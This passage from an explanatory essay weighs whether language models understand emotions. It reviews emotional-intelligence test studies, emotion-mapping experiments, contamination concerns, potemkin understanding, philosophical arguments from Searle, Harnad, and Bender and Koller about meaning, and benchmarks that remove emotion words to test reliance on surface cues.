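In a second study, Schlegel and colleagues had ChatGPT-4 write new items for all five tests. They first gave it the correct answers to any questions it had got wrong. Then they asked it to write scenarios with answer options and decide which options were correct. It produced 105 scenarios.

To check for copying, the researchers asked 434 people to rate how similar the new scenarios were to the original ones, on a scale from 1 to 7. For 88% of the new scenarios, no original was rated 5 or higher for similarity. Most of the rest shared a theme with an original scenario but differed in the details. For instance, ChatGPT's Susan is anxious about an upcoming flight, while Martina in the original test has a phobia of flying and has just won a contract that requires her to fly.

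Another 467 people then took both the original and the new version of one of the tests, without knowing that ChatGPT had written anything. The two versions were equally difficult, within a margin the researchers had set beforehand, so people chose the answers ChatGPT considered correct about as often as they chose the original test authors' answers. The researchers could not establish equivalence in clarity, realism or several other qualities, although all the differences were small (less than a quarter of a standard deviation).

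People's scores on the two versions had a correlation of 0.46, which Schlegel and colleagues call strong. That is rather low for two versions of the same test, though some of the shortfall will be because short tests are imprecise.

The paper concludes that models can give answers "consistent with accurate knowledge about human emotions". In *Can Large Language Models reason about emotions like humans?*, a post about the study, the researchers go further, saying that solving and writing such tests reflects a high level of conceptual understanding. They restrict this claim to understanding what others feel, not sharing the feeling. They also note that tidy test scenarios are easier than real conversations, and that the tests come from Australia and Switzerland and may not suit other cultures.

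### Changing one fact at a time

Amy comes from an earlier study, *Human-like Affective Cognition in Foundation Models* (Gandhi, Lynch and colleagues, 2024). Its design is better suited to the argument for understanding because the researchers systematically varied the facts of each story.

The stories follow a template in which an outcome and two appraisals together cause an emotion. A language model filled in the details for 20 background stories. In Amy's story, the first appraisal depends on which college she wants, and the second on whether she thinks she can influence the decision. Each appraisal has two options and there are two possible outcomes, so her story has eight versions. When Amy doesn't get the college she wanted, the template predicts frustration if she thought she could influence the decision and disappointment if she thought it was mostly random.

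In each question, Gandhi and colleagues left out one of the four facts and asked for it. Some questions left out the emotion, while in others the reader had to infer from Amy's joy which college she had wanted. Half of the stories used appraisals of whether the outcome was safe and expected instead of appraisals about goals and control. A second set of questions added a picture of the character's face, for a total of 1,280.

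The researchers asked 567 people these questions, collected about 20 answers to each question, and treated the most common answer as the right one. The table gives results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on questions without pictures. The figures for people show how often one person agreed with the majority of the others.

| Missing fact | Guessing | People | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion (goals and control stories) | 25% | 64% | 62% |
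| Outcome (goals and control stories) | 50% | 92% | 87% |
| Outcome (safety and expectation stories) | 50% | 76% | 89% |
| Whether the character felt in control | 50% | 73% | 87% |
| Whether the character saw the outcome as safe | 50% | 70% | 61% |

GPT-4 inferred what the character had wanted in 89% of cases when it reasoned step by step, and in 71% when it did not. People agreed with one another on this 86% of the time. Step-by-step reasoning raised agreement with people by about seven percentage points across all three models in the study (the third was Gemini 1.5 Pro).

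The same sentences recur in different combinations, so surface cues are a poor explanation of these results. Inferring a wish from an emotion, as well as an emotion from a wish, also comes close to part of what understanding emotions requires, which is knowing how a feeling would change if the situation changed. However, Claude was well behind people on safety, and adding a picture of the character's face lowered its score on outcomes in the goals and control stories from 87% to 73%.

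### A map of emotions from similarity judgements

A model that answers "relief" might be repeating a word that its training data associates with departing bosses. In the news report *硅基生命？* ("Silicon-Based Life?"), Zhao (2026) writes that the researcher Changde Du thinks many earlier results could be repetition of this kind, because most studies asked models directly for emotion labels or ratings. Du's team wanted to study how models organise emotions without giving them a list of labels. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the results on 4 December 2026.

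In *Multimodal large language models converge on the human-like geometry of abstract emotion*, Du, Lu and colleagues used 2,180 short videos chosen to provoke emotions. One model watched the videos, and a text-only model read descriptions of them. In each trial, a model compared three videos and picked the one whose emotional effect differed most from the other two. The researchers collected more than 12 million of these choices.

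They then used an algorithm to work out a map from the choices. It gives each video a list of 30 numbers, none of them negative. To get the similarity of two videos, it multiplies their first numbers together, then their second numbers and so on, and adds up the products. If the three pairs in a trial have similarities *a*, *b* and *c*, the predicted probability that the model groups the first pair together, and so rejects the third video, is

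e^*a* / (e^*a* + e^*b* + e^*c*).

For example, if the three pairs have similarities of 2, 1 and 0, the first pair has a probability of about 67%. The algorithm adjusts the numbers until the predicted probabilities fit the choices as well as possible, while keeping most of the numbers close to zero.

The resulting maps grouped videos by recognisable emotion, with gradual transitions between some groups, such as from funny clips to frightening ones. Their 30 components correlated with people's ratings of the same videos on 34 emotion categories and 14 scales such as pleasantness. The map from the model that processed the videos also predicted the brain activity of five people who had watched them. In regions involved in thinking about other people, it predicted activity at least as well as human ratings of the videos did.

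It is less clear that the method kept labels out. *Bridging the behavior-neural gap* (Du, Lu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, gives the full prompts. The researchers didn't give the models a list of emotions, but each model had to describe its "evoked emotional response" to each video before choosing. A model could therefore label one clip "fear" and two "amusement", then pick the clip with the odd label. The earlier version reports 7.1 million choices from one model and 5.5 million from the other, which matches the later total, so the published map was probably made using the same prompts.

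The task also concerns what a clip makes a viewer feel, and doesn't require a model to say why or what a person in the clip wanted. The map is good evidence that the models' judgements have a rich structure resembling that of people's. It is weaker evidence of emotion understanding than Gandhi and colleagues' experiment, which has far fewer answers but varies the facts behind the emotion.

Wu et al. (2026), however, found in *Customizing Visual Emotion Evaluation for MLLMs* that even strong models such as GPT-4o were far behind people at judging emotions in images. The models were relatively poor at recognising that different viewers may respond differently to the same image.

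### Could the models have seen the answers?

The full item lists of the STEU, STEM and GEMOK-Blends are online, so a model's training data might have included the test questions. Researchers call this contamination, and it would make a high score much weaker evidence of understanding, as it would for a student who had seen the exam.

Schlegel and colleagues' second study shows that ChatGPT-4 could do more than reproduce existing test items, since most of its scenarios were new and people largely agreed with the answers. But writing a scenario for a chosen emotion may be easier than recognising the emotion in somebody else's scenario, and ChatGPT was given the original items as examples. The 81% score comes entirely from the published tests, so giving the new items to the other five models would have been a more direct check of whether models can recognise emotions in unfamiliar scenarios.

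Memorisation is a less likely explanation of Gandhi and colleagues' results, because they produced their stories for the experiment. Their models had surely read about college applications, but so have most people, and anyone needs some general familiarity with a subject to understand a story about it. Memorisation is even less likely to explain the similarity judgements, because there are about 1.7 billion ways to choose three of the 2,180 videos and nobody had published a list of the odd ones out.

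### Who decides what the right answer is?

Alfonso might well feel joy when his supervisor leaves, but "joy" is a wrong answer on the STEU. A person who chooses it has not obviously misunderstood Alfonso's situation, and may just use the word more broadly than appraisal theorists do.

Before collecting any human answers, Gandhi and colleagues assigned an emotion to each story based on theory. In the stories about safety and expectation, these theoretical answers agreed with people's answers only 41% of the time, while people agreed with each other 69% of the time, so the researchers used the majority's answer as the standard.

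The STEU has a different answer key, which may match ordinary judgement better. But the finding suggests that some of the models' lead, 81% to 56%, may come from training on a great deal of psychology, including how psychologists define relief and joy. Undergraduates who had not studied psychology would be at a disadvantage even if they understood Alfonso well.

Using the majority's answer avoids this problem but favours conventional responses. A program that always gave the most popular answer would score 100% in Gandhi and colleagues' experiment, while a thoughtful person who sometimes disagreed would score lower. Claude scored higher than the average person at judging whether a character felt in control, which means its answers were more typical, but not necessarily more perceptive.

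Conventional answers are often right when a story contains only three sentences about a stranger. A test needs a character with unusual wishes to distinguish understanding from giving the conventional answer. Amy's story helps because the text states what she wants and the researchers reverse it in half of the versions. ChatGPT's new items help less, because ChatGPT chose the correct answers itself. People agreed with those answers about as often as with the originals, which shows that it can give conventional answers. Similarity judgements need no answer key, but Du and colleagues checked their map against average human ratings, so that check also measures agreement with convention.

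### Tests that rely on human mistakes

An exam contains only a few of the questions an examiner could ask. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue that a few questions are enough to test people because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get the definition wrong and write bad haikus, while someone who defines it correctly can usually write one. If models make other kinds of mistakes, a test that works for people may be weak evidence that a model understands.

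Mancoridis and colleagues formalise this by treating an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that marks every relevant piece of text as valid (1) or invalid (0). They call the correct interpretation *f\**. A "keystone" is a smallest possible set of questions where any human interpretation that agrees with *f\** on the set also agrees with it everywhere else. A model has "potemkin understanding" if it answers every question in a keystone correctly but departs from *f\** elsewhere. The name refers to Potemkin villages, which were façades with nothing behind them.

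In the main experiment, seven models defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The definitions were right 94% of the time. Models that had defined a concept correctly still failed 40% of the time when asked to produce an example that met given conditions, and equally often when asked to edit an example. They also misjudged whether something was an example in roughly 28% of cases. (The paper gives this as 0.55, on a scale where 1 is as bad as guessing.) For instance, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme but then wrote lines that did not rhyme, and recognised that they did not.

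The experiment did not cover naming emotions, and the models it tested are now old. Mancoridis and colleagues also claim that people would do better, but they support this with examples of odd mistakes rather than human scores. Human scores would have been more convincing, because many people can define the sunk cost fallacy and still fail to notice it in a friend's story.

The objection is still serious for the emotional intelligence tests. A person who picks "relief" for Alfonso can almost certainly also say that he would have felt differently if he had liked his supervisor. We can't assume the same of a model. In the EmoTrigger experiment, Llama 2 named emotions well but was poor at identifying their triggers, which would be strange in a person.

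A test can still be valid for models whose mistakes differ from ours, as long as it contains questions that a model with a wrong interpretation would fail. In practice, this means asking about the same situation in several ways. Mancoridis and colleagues found that adding more questions to their keystones only modestly improved predictions of a model's later performance, but the added questions were all of one type, judging whether something was an example of the concept.

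The newer emotion studies test a wider range of abilities. ChatGPT-4 both answered test items and wrote usable ones, the kind of combination that models failed at in the potemkin experiment. The models that Gandhi and colleagues tested reasoned about the same stories in several directions. But Claude was better than people at inferring control and worse at inferring safety, so a good score on one was a poor guide to the other. The similarity judgements were consistent enough for a map based on some of them to predict others, which is evidence against conflicting ideas about emotion, although a consistent map could still leave out the reasons for the feelings.

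Cappelen and Dever argue that human benchmarks are the wrong way to measure an alien mind, so an uneven profile would not surprise them. They imagine aliens with perfect memories who conclude that forgetful humans have no minds. Their argument protects models from some unfair criticism, but it also makes the models' lead of 81% to 56% less impressive than it first appears.

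## The case that text alone cannot supply the meaning

Some philosophers and linguists think that no test on text could show whether a model understands, whereas critics and defenders of emotion labels mostly agree that a good enough test could. These philosophers and linguists think a model might correctly answer every question about the cancelled exam, in every variation, without knowing what any word of the email means. In a 2022 survey of language researchers, described in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), roughly half of the respondents thought that training on text alone could give a model some real understanding of language.

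### Searle's Chinese room

The best-known argument of this kind is in Searle's *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980). It concerns programs that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote in the 1970s to answer questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. People who are asked whether he ate it say no, although the story doesn't say, and Schank's programs could give the same sort of answer. Some enthusiasts held that such programs literally understood the stories, and Searle set out to show that they did not.

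Searle imagines himself locked in a room. He knows no Chinese, and the characters are meaningless squiggles to him. People outside pass him three batches of Chinese writing, along with rules in English for matching characters by their shapes and for choosing which characters to pass back. He doesn't know that the people outside call the first batch a script (in Schank's case, general information about restaurants), the second a story, the third questions, and what he passes back "answers". The rules eventually become so good that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's.

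Suppose the story is the prepared student's message about the exam, written in Chinese, and the question is how he feels. The man in the room follows the rules and passes out the characters for "frustrated". If somebody rewrites one sentence so that the student hasn't opened a book, the man passes out the characters for "relieved" instead. He would do well in the experiment about Amy's college applications. His answers would even be grounded in the event, since they depend on what the message says happened. Yet he doesn't know that the message is about a student and an exam.

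If the people outside switch to English, the man's answers are equally good, but now he knows what the words mean. Searle concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding, because a person could run the same program and understand nothing. He still thinks machines can understand, since he counts brains as machines, and he thinks an artificial machine with the same causal powers as a brain could understand too.

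One reply is that the man is only part of a system, which also includes the rulebook and his scratch paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and work outdoors. The system would then be part of him, and since he still wouldn't understand Chinese, the system wouldn't either. That conclusion doesn't follow, because something can be true of a part of a person without being true of the person. For example, a man who weighs 80 kilograms has a brain that weighs about 1.4 kilograms.

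Searle also finds it absurd that a man and some bits of paper could together understand anything. Many readers agree, but the picture of a man with a pencil may be misleading them. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 needs roughly 16 billion multiplications and additions to write each word or part of a word. Doing one calculation a second, the man would need about 500 years to write a single word or part of a word. Speed may well be irrelevant to understanding, but it is hard to trust a strong intuition about a process that nobody can picture.

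Searle argues that putting the program in a robot with a camera and arms would not help either, because the camera's signals would reach the man as more squiggles. His argument therefore applies as much to a model trained on video from every exam hall in the country as to one trained only on text.

Another objection is that we judge other people's understanding only by their behaviour, as the teacher does with a pupil. Searle replies that the issue is what we attribute to people when we say they understand, not how we know that they do. He concedes that if a robot behaved just like a person over a wide range of situations, it would be "rational and indeed irresistible" to credit it with a mind, as long as we knew nothing more about it. But he thinks we should change our view if we learn that a formal program produced the behaviour. On this account, correct emotion judgements are some evidence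 that an unknown creature understands, but no evidence that a language model does, because we already know that it runs a program. The argument therefore depends on the claim that a program cannot be enough for understanding, and the evidence for that claim is our intuition about the room.

### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

Stevan Harnad's symbol grounding problem (1990) develops the same worry but allows for a solution. Harnad asked how symbols could have meaning for the system that uses them, rather than a meaning "parasitic on the meanings in our heads" (quoted in *An Essay concerning machine understanding*, 2024). *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) gives the example of a book, whose symbols have meaning only for its readers.

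Harnad compares the problem to learning Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. English speakers can see the difficulty by looking up "exam" and pretending not to know any of the words in the definition. "Exam" leads to "test", "test" leads to "questions" and "knowledge", and after enough steps the reader is back at "test". The reader might learn that "exam" and "test" mean nearly the same thing, but not what either means.

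His solution is to connect some of the symbols to the senses. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) describes the two kinds of non-symbolic representation he proposed. Iconic representations are analogues of what reaches the senses, and allow us to tell one input from another. Categorical representations keep only selected features, which allow us to identify something as a desk or a sheet of paper. Once a basic set of words is connected to the senses in this way, other words can get their meaning from combinations of them. For example, a child who has never sat an exam can learn that it is a set of questions people answer in silence at desks, and that some people fail.

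Harnad therefore doesn't require direct experience of everything a word is about. According to *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Mollo and Millière, 2023), his criticism covers only programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules, whereas Searle's also covers neural networks, and Harnad hoped that combining the two would solve the grounding problem. The problem still seems to arise for language models, although they are neural networks, because they work internally with vectors, which are lists of numbers, and a list of numbers is no more obviously about exams than a Chinese character is.

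### The octopus on the cable

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, apply the worry directly to language models. ("NLU" stands for natural language understanding.) They argue that a system trained only on form, meaning the observable marks or sounds of language, cannot learn meaning. They define meaning as a relation

*M* ⊆ *E* × *I*,

which is a set of pairs (*e*, *i*). In each pair, *e* is an expression and *i* is a communicative intent that someone can use it to convey. To understand an expression is to get from *e* to *i*. Both students might text a friend "They've cancelled the exam!", one to share her relief and the other in the hope of sympathy, so a single *e* belongs to two pairs. The intents concern things outside language, and a model's training text contains only the expressions.

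In their thought experiment, two people, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A itself. Small talk goes well. When A describes a coconut catapult she has invented, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to say that sort of thing. Then a bear attacks, and A asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus doesn't know what sticks or bears are, so A would realise that she wasn't talking to B, if she survived the attack.

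Replying to someone's feelings seems closer to the small talk, which the octopus could manage, than to the bear attack, which it could not. If A were the prepared student, the octopus could answer her news about the exam with "Oh no, after all that work!", because it had seen B send similar messages when A's plans fell through. A would feel understood, but according to Bender and Koller, she would be supplying all the meaning herself by assuming that a friend had meant the words.

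The story combines a claim about what text can teach with a prediction that a system trained only on form would fail "a sufficiently sensitive test". Bender and Koller sent a message about the bear to GPT-2, a model from 2019, and it replied "You're not going to get away with this!" Any leading chatbot of 2026 does far better and can usually work out what a short computer program will output, another task that Bender and Koller thought impossible for a system trained only on the text of programs.

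Bender and Koller could fairly answer that these chatbots have learned from more than form. Their paper exempts systems that train on reading comprehension questions, because the answers show how pieces of text are related in meaning. It also allows that a system might learn meaning from text combined with photographs, or with signs of whether a conversation succeeded. Companies now train chatbots on images and on people's ratings of their answers. As they stated it, Bender and Koller's argument therefore covers few of the systems that people talk to. It may not even cover a small program trained on GoEmotions, where every comment has labels that people chose.

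Bender and Koller also discuss programs that learn to translate from separate collections of text in two languages, without example translations. They write that if these programs became as accurate as ordinary translation programs, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, but it might instead show that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. Someone could likewise say that if a model correctly judges the emotions in every story, then judging emotions doesn't require understanding. Anyone who says this about every possible test is no longer making predictions about models and needs another argument, such as Searle's.

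### Meaning from other words and other speakers

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject the assumption that words get their meaning mainly from a connection to things. "Perpetual motion machine" means something, although no such machine can exist. They argue that a concept's meaning lies mostly in its role, which is how it relates to other concepts. A postage stamp, for example, could be made of glass, and intelligent ants might use a pheromone. It is a stamp because somebody pays for it and attaches it to a letter so that the letter will be delivered.

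The word "exam" fits this view well. People sit exams on paper, at keyboards and in conversation with an examiner, and all of these relate to studying, passing and failing in the same way. Those relations also explain why the cancellation is good news for one student and bad news for the other. A model that tracks these relations has a good part of the meaning of "exam".

Piantadosi and Hill think a model can learn these relations from text because people's concepts shaped the text, much as we can work out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements. They cite a model that learned only from text but recovered much of how colours resemble one another. The octopus lacks part of the concept of a coconut, including what coconuts look like, just as people who don't know that water is H₂O lack part of the concept of water. They accept that models also lack other things, such as knowledge of the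 goals and desires behind people's words. That knowledge matters a good deal for understanding emotions.

A dictionary also records how words relate to each other, so Harnad's example is a problem for this view. One answer is that a huge body of text gives vastly more relations for each word than a dictionary does. Bender and Koller deny that the amount of text makes any difference. Piantadosi and Hill treat this as an empirical question that researchers can investigate only by examining how a model's internal states relate to each other.

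A sceptic may still insist that a model's word "exam" has to be about exams. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, argue that a model's words may refer to things because of where the model got them. They describe Luke, who has read only one sentence about the mathematician Peano, which says that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete. In fact, Gödel did. When Luke repeats the sentence in a text message, he says something false about Peano, even though the only substantive thing he believes about Peano is true of Gödel. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, they would not be saying anything about anyone. The difference is that Luke belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. A model learned "exam" from people whose use of the word goes back to real exams. If the model counts as part of their community, its word refers to exams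 too.

Mandelkern and Linzen call the question of membership tricky and don't claim to have settled it. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) objects that a speaker can intend to refer to someone without knowing anything about their nature, so Luke's ignorance doesn't show that reference is possible without any intention. Whether a model has intentions is part of the dispute.

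Mandelkern and Linzen claim only that a model's words may refer. If they are right, sceptics lose one reason for saying that a model cannot understand. But referring to something is not evidence of understanding, since Luke refers to Peano while knowing next to nothing about him.

The same is true of vectors. Suppose a pattern of numbers appears inside a model whenever a text describes relief. The pattern might be about relief, or researchers might merely interpret it that way. Mandelkern and Linzen count Mollo and Millière among those who think that the history of words could explain how a model's words refer. If this idea extends to the pattern, its connection to relief doesn't depend on an interpreter, because training produced it from texts people wrote about real relief. That would answer Harnad's complaint about parasitic meaning without requiring the model to have sensors such as a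 camera. But the pattern would have the same history however well the model used it.

### Does "grief" need a body?

It is harder to argue that a model understands emotion words than that it understands "exam". A child can put together the idea of an exam from desks, questions and marks, but it's less clear that anyone could put together the idea of grief from other words. Part of knowing what "grief" means seems to be knowing how it feels, and if James was right, to feel grief is to feel changes in the body. In Harnad's terms, "grief" may be one of the basic words that need a direct connection to experience.

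Some psychologists believe that all concepts depend on sensory and emotional experience to some extent. Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, cite evidence that emotion concepts rely more than other abstract concepts on interoception, the sense of what is happening inside one's own body. A model has never had a tight chest or a sinking stomach. (Bender and Koller's octopus at least feels lonely, which is why it cuts the cable.)

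In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested how much a model without a body can learn about the things words refer to. They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two early Google models, PaLM and Gemini, to rate thousands of English words, and compared the results with existing human ratings. Some questions were about emotion, such as whether a word is good or bad. Others were about how far people experience what the word refers to through each sense, or by moving particular parts of the body.

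The researchers checked whether a model agreed with individual people as well as people agreed with one another. In 16 of 28 comparisons on emotion and other dimensions that don't directly concern the senses or movement, they found no evidence that the model did worse. The same was true of 4 of 24 comparisons for the senses and 2 of 20 for movement. However, GPT-4's average ratings correlated with people's at 0.93 for how good or bad a word is, but at only 0.64 for how exciting it is, which is lower than the 0.76 for touch.

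Xu and colleagues take this to suggest that fully human-like concepts may require experience of the world. But the result only weakly supports the claim about "grief". Interoception, which they count as one of the senses, bears most directly on that claim. Three of the models differed greatly from people on it, but GPT-4 fell short by only about a tenth of a standard deviation, even though neither text nor pictures could have given it bodily sensations.

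Because the ChatGPT models kept replying that they had no body, the researchers asked how far "human beings" experience each thing. The ratings therefore measure a model's knowledge of human experience, which a reader of the student's message also needs. But they cover only very basic knowledge, such as the fact that grief is bad.

Models seem able to answer questions about feelings but tend not to mention them otherwise, much as people can know something that doesn't come to mind until they are asked. Chlapanis and colleagues asked 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which properties or situations came to mind for 293 abstract nouns. The models mentioned emotions and inner states much less often than people had, and gave many more word associations. The best model's answers correlated with people's at only 0.37, compared with an estimated 0.97 between groups of people. The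 people were given German nouns and the models English translations, which may explain some of the gap, but an experiment with different words gave a similar result.

When the models instead rated how strongly nouns were related to emotion, touch and so on, the best correlation was 0.76, compared with about 0.89 for people. An emotion test consists of direct questions about feelings, so it probably measures models' best performance. A model that scores well may still be less likely than a person to mention feelings unprompted.

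### People who have never felt pain

A few people are born unable to feel pain, so researchers can study how much someone can know about a feeling they have never had. Danziger, Prkachin and Willer (2006), in *Is pain the price of empathy?*, compared a group of them with people who feel pain normally. Neurocritic's blog post *Misery and Empathy* (2006) describes the tests. The 12 patients read about situations such as a mosquito bite, or having a tooth drilled without a painkiller, and rated how painful each would be from 1 to 10. Their ratings of other people's pain did not differ from the comparison group's, and they were about as likely to see pain in facial expressions.

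The patients did give lower and more variable pain ratings when they watched video clips of accidents, such as a gymnast falling from a bar, in which they couldn't see the injured person's face or hear any cries. Patients who scored higher for emotional empathy on a questionnaire tended to rate the pain higher.

*The empathic powers of those who can't feel pain* (Jarrett, 2009) describes a later experiment in which Danziger's team scanned the brains of 13 patients and 13 other people while they watched injuries and pained faces. Two areas associated with pain became active in both groups. In the patients only, higher empathy scores went with more activity in regions involved in taking another person's perspective. The researchers suggest that the patients used perspective-taking to compensate for being unable to simulate the pain.

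The 2006 questionnaire is much like an emotion test for a language model, since it describes a situation in words and asks how it would feel. The patients' answers show that people can learn a lot about a feeling from what others say and do, and that a written test can entirely miss the absence of that feeling. The difference appeared only when the patients had to judge a fall without any sign from the person who fell.

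The study had only 12 patients, so it could have missed a modest difference on the questionnaire. And the patients lack only one kind of feeling. They have presumably been frightened, embarrassed and bereaved, and Jarrett mentions that they may draw on experience of psychological pain to empathise with physical pain. A model may have nothing comparable to draw on. The two studies are good evidence against the claim that people must have had a particular feeling to judge it in others, but they don't show whether someone who had never felt anything could judge feelings in others.

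### Having an emotion and understanding one

Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, argue that emotions have two functions: interpreting a situation in its context and reorganising how a person's mind works in response. Fear, for example, narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act. After reviewing Anthropic's study of emotion concepts inside its model Claude, they conclude that Claude partly performs the first function but has not been shown to perform the second. In their view, Claude has learned to represent emotion concepts, which falls short of having emotions. They don't base this conclusion on Claude's lack of a body, and they don't think an emotion requires conscious feeling.

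Someone reading about the cancelled exam hardly needs the second function. The student may be unable to think about anything else all evening, while his flatmate can understand why and still concentrate. To understand, the flatmate needs a good concept of frustration and the ability to apply it to this student. Goldenberg and Gross allow that Claude has such concepts, so their argument that it lacks emotions doesn't show that it fails to understand them. Their concession doesn't establish that Claude understands emotions either, because anyone can have a concept and misapply it.

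### What weight emotion tests can still have

Anyone who accepts Searle's argument should give emotion tests no weight as evidence of understanding. The same goes for tests on leases and chemistry textbooks, since his argument isn't specific to emotions. People who rely on a model still need to know whether its answer changes from "frustrated" to "relieved" when the student hasn't studied.

Tests carry much more weight if, as Bender and Koller predict, a system without meaning must eventually go wrong. A long run of correct answers about unfamiliar situations would then be evidence that the system has learned some meaning, or that the task doesn't require it. The second explanation becomes less plausible as the situations become more varied. A test of messages that call only for sympathy would show very little, because the octopus could pass it.

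Emotion tests matter most if Piantadosi and Hill are right. Relief and frustration differ in how an event relates to what a person wanted, and a good test varies that relation. On their view, a model whose answers follow those changes has part of the meaning of both words, and the answers are about the most direct behavioural evidence of this that a test can give.

The claim about "grief" limits what a written test can show, but it doesn't make the test worthless. No written test could establish that a model knows how grief feels, and the pain questionnaire did not detect the absence of feeling even in people. But a test can examine every part of emotion understanding, including how the feeling would differ in another situation. If the feeling is also part of the word's meaning, a model that does well has an incomplete grasp of "grief", much as the patients may have an incomplete grasp of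 "pain", though nobody would say that the patients don't understand a sentence about having a tooth drilled.

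## Whether models respond to the situation or to surface cues

GoEmotions includes the comment "I've never been this sad in my life!" A program can correctly answer "sadness" from the word "sad" alone, whether or not it understands the writer's situation. *AIPsy-Affect* (2026) points out that most of the texts researchers use to study how models process emotion have the same problem, because their wording signals the emotion.

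To find out whether a model's answer depends on the situation or on surface cues, researchers have to vary the two separately. If they remove the cues but keep the event, or change a detail that shouldn't affect the feeling, a label based on the event should stay the same. If they change what the event means to the person, the label should change too. People who see understanding in emotion labels expect models to pass such tests, while people who call the labels hollow expect them to fail.

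### Rewording comments until the cues are gone

Sosea and Caragea (2025), in *Hard Emotion Test Evaluation Sets for Language Models*, trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, separately on GoEmotions and on CancerEmo, a collection of sentences from an online health forum. They picked out the test comments that BERT labelled correctly, and five undergraduates reworded these to remove emotion words and other giveaways while keeping the meaning and the emotion. After each attempt, the student saw BERT's confidence in the right label, and stopped once BERT mislabelled the comment or after four attempts.

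Sometimes one attempt was enough. A student changed "thank you" to "shout out to you" in a comment about easy money, and BERT's confidence that the writer was grateful fell from 0.99 to 0.21. Another comment took four attempts. In the original, the writer's wife had left, and the writer was "just broken" and had relapsed after seven years clean. The final version said that the wife "not wanting to be with me" had led the writer to "pick up my old habits", and BERT no longer labelled it "sadness".

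The table gives F1 scores for BERT and ChatGPT as the students made more attempts. Every column also includes the comments that BERT got wrong from the start.

| Collection and model | Original | One attempt | Up to two | Up to three | Up to four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoEmotions, BERT | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| GoEmotions, ChatGPT | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| CancerEmo, BERT | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
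| CancerEmo, ChatGPT | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.16 |

BERT was bound to end up near zero, because the students kept changing the wording until it failed. ChatGPT's fall is more informative, since nobody chose the wording to mislead ChatGPT. Rewording alone doesn't lower its score much. When the researchers had a program translate the GoEmotions comments into another language and back, which changes the phrasing but keeps many of the emotion words, ChatGPT's score fell only to 0.59.

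Sosea and Caragea conclude that models often "rely blindly on surface-level lexical cues". That follows only if the rewording preserved the emotion, and I doubt it always did. Somebody who writes "shout out to you", for example, could be grateful or just amused.

A second group of annotators checked 175 comments from each collection and mostly agreed that the meaning and emotion were unchanged. But it is easier to agree that two texts express the same emotion than to name that emotion from the vaguer one alone. The researchers did not measure how well people can name it, so ChatGPT's performance may have fallen partly because some comments had become ambiguous to people too.

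Some rewordings also added cues for the wrong emotion. In the paper's example, "amazing, I love when the rules change just before the deadline", the writer is angry, but a reader who ignores the deadline will answer "joy". Misleading comments are therefore a good test. By the fourth attempt, they were nearly as common as comments that still contained a word for the right emotion, but the paper does not give models' scores for them separately.

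The experiment is strong evidence that BERT relied on emotion words. It is weaker evidence about ChatGPT, partly because the paper doesn't specify the version tested.

### One event, two people and no emotion words

*Chiaroscuro for Emotions* (Bommana, Saim and Jiang, 2026) introduces CHIARO, a benchmark of 1,000 one-sentence scenes written without emotion words. In each scene, the same event pleases one person and upsets another, as the cancelled exam does. In one, a wedge jams a bedroom door. The daughter inside knows the door will stay shut, while her mother in the hallway thinks somebody is forcing it. The right answers are relief for the daughter and fear for the mother.

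GPT-5.2 wrote the scenes, taking ideas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The researchers banned about 70 words and phrases, including "happy", "sad", "smiles" and "slumped shoulders". Two annotators labelled every scene separately and settled their differences by discussion.

The researchers tested seven language models, which had to choose among five emotions for each person. GPT-5.5 did best, with an F1 score of 67.3 out of 100, and the smallest model, Qwen3.5-9B, scored 59.9. Guessing would score about 20. The researchers also tested existing programs trained specifically to label emotions. The best of these scores 79.6 on GoEmotions comments with the same ten emotions, but only 29.0 on CHIARO.

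That contrast is the most useful result. A program trained to match wording to emotions does little better than guessing once the emotion words are removed, though this is partly because it labels a whole text and cannot be asked about one person in it. GPT-5.5 must be using something in the scene other than the emotion words.

GPT-5.5 scored about 26 points below the two human annotators, who scored 93.0. This overstates the gap between the model and people, because the researchers scored the annotators against answers the two had agreed on together. Before their discussions, the annotators chose the same emotion 84% of the time for the pleased person and 89% for the upset one, which is a better guide to how another reader would do.

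GPT-5.5's mistakes were also rather narrow. It recognised 96% of the cases of relief but only 20% of the cases of joy, mostly because it answered "relief" far too often. As with Alfonso in the emotional intelligence test, someone can follow the story and still miss this fine distinction.

A more serious limit of CHIARO is that the five options for each person were either all positive or all negative. The models therefore never had to work out who was pleased and who was upset, which depends directly on what each person wanted.

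### The same argument for a man and a woman

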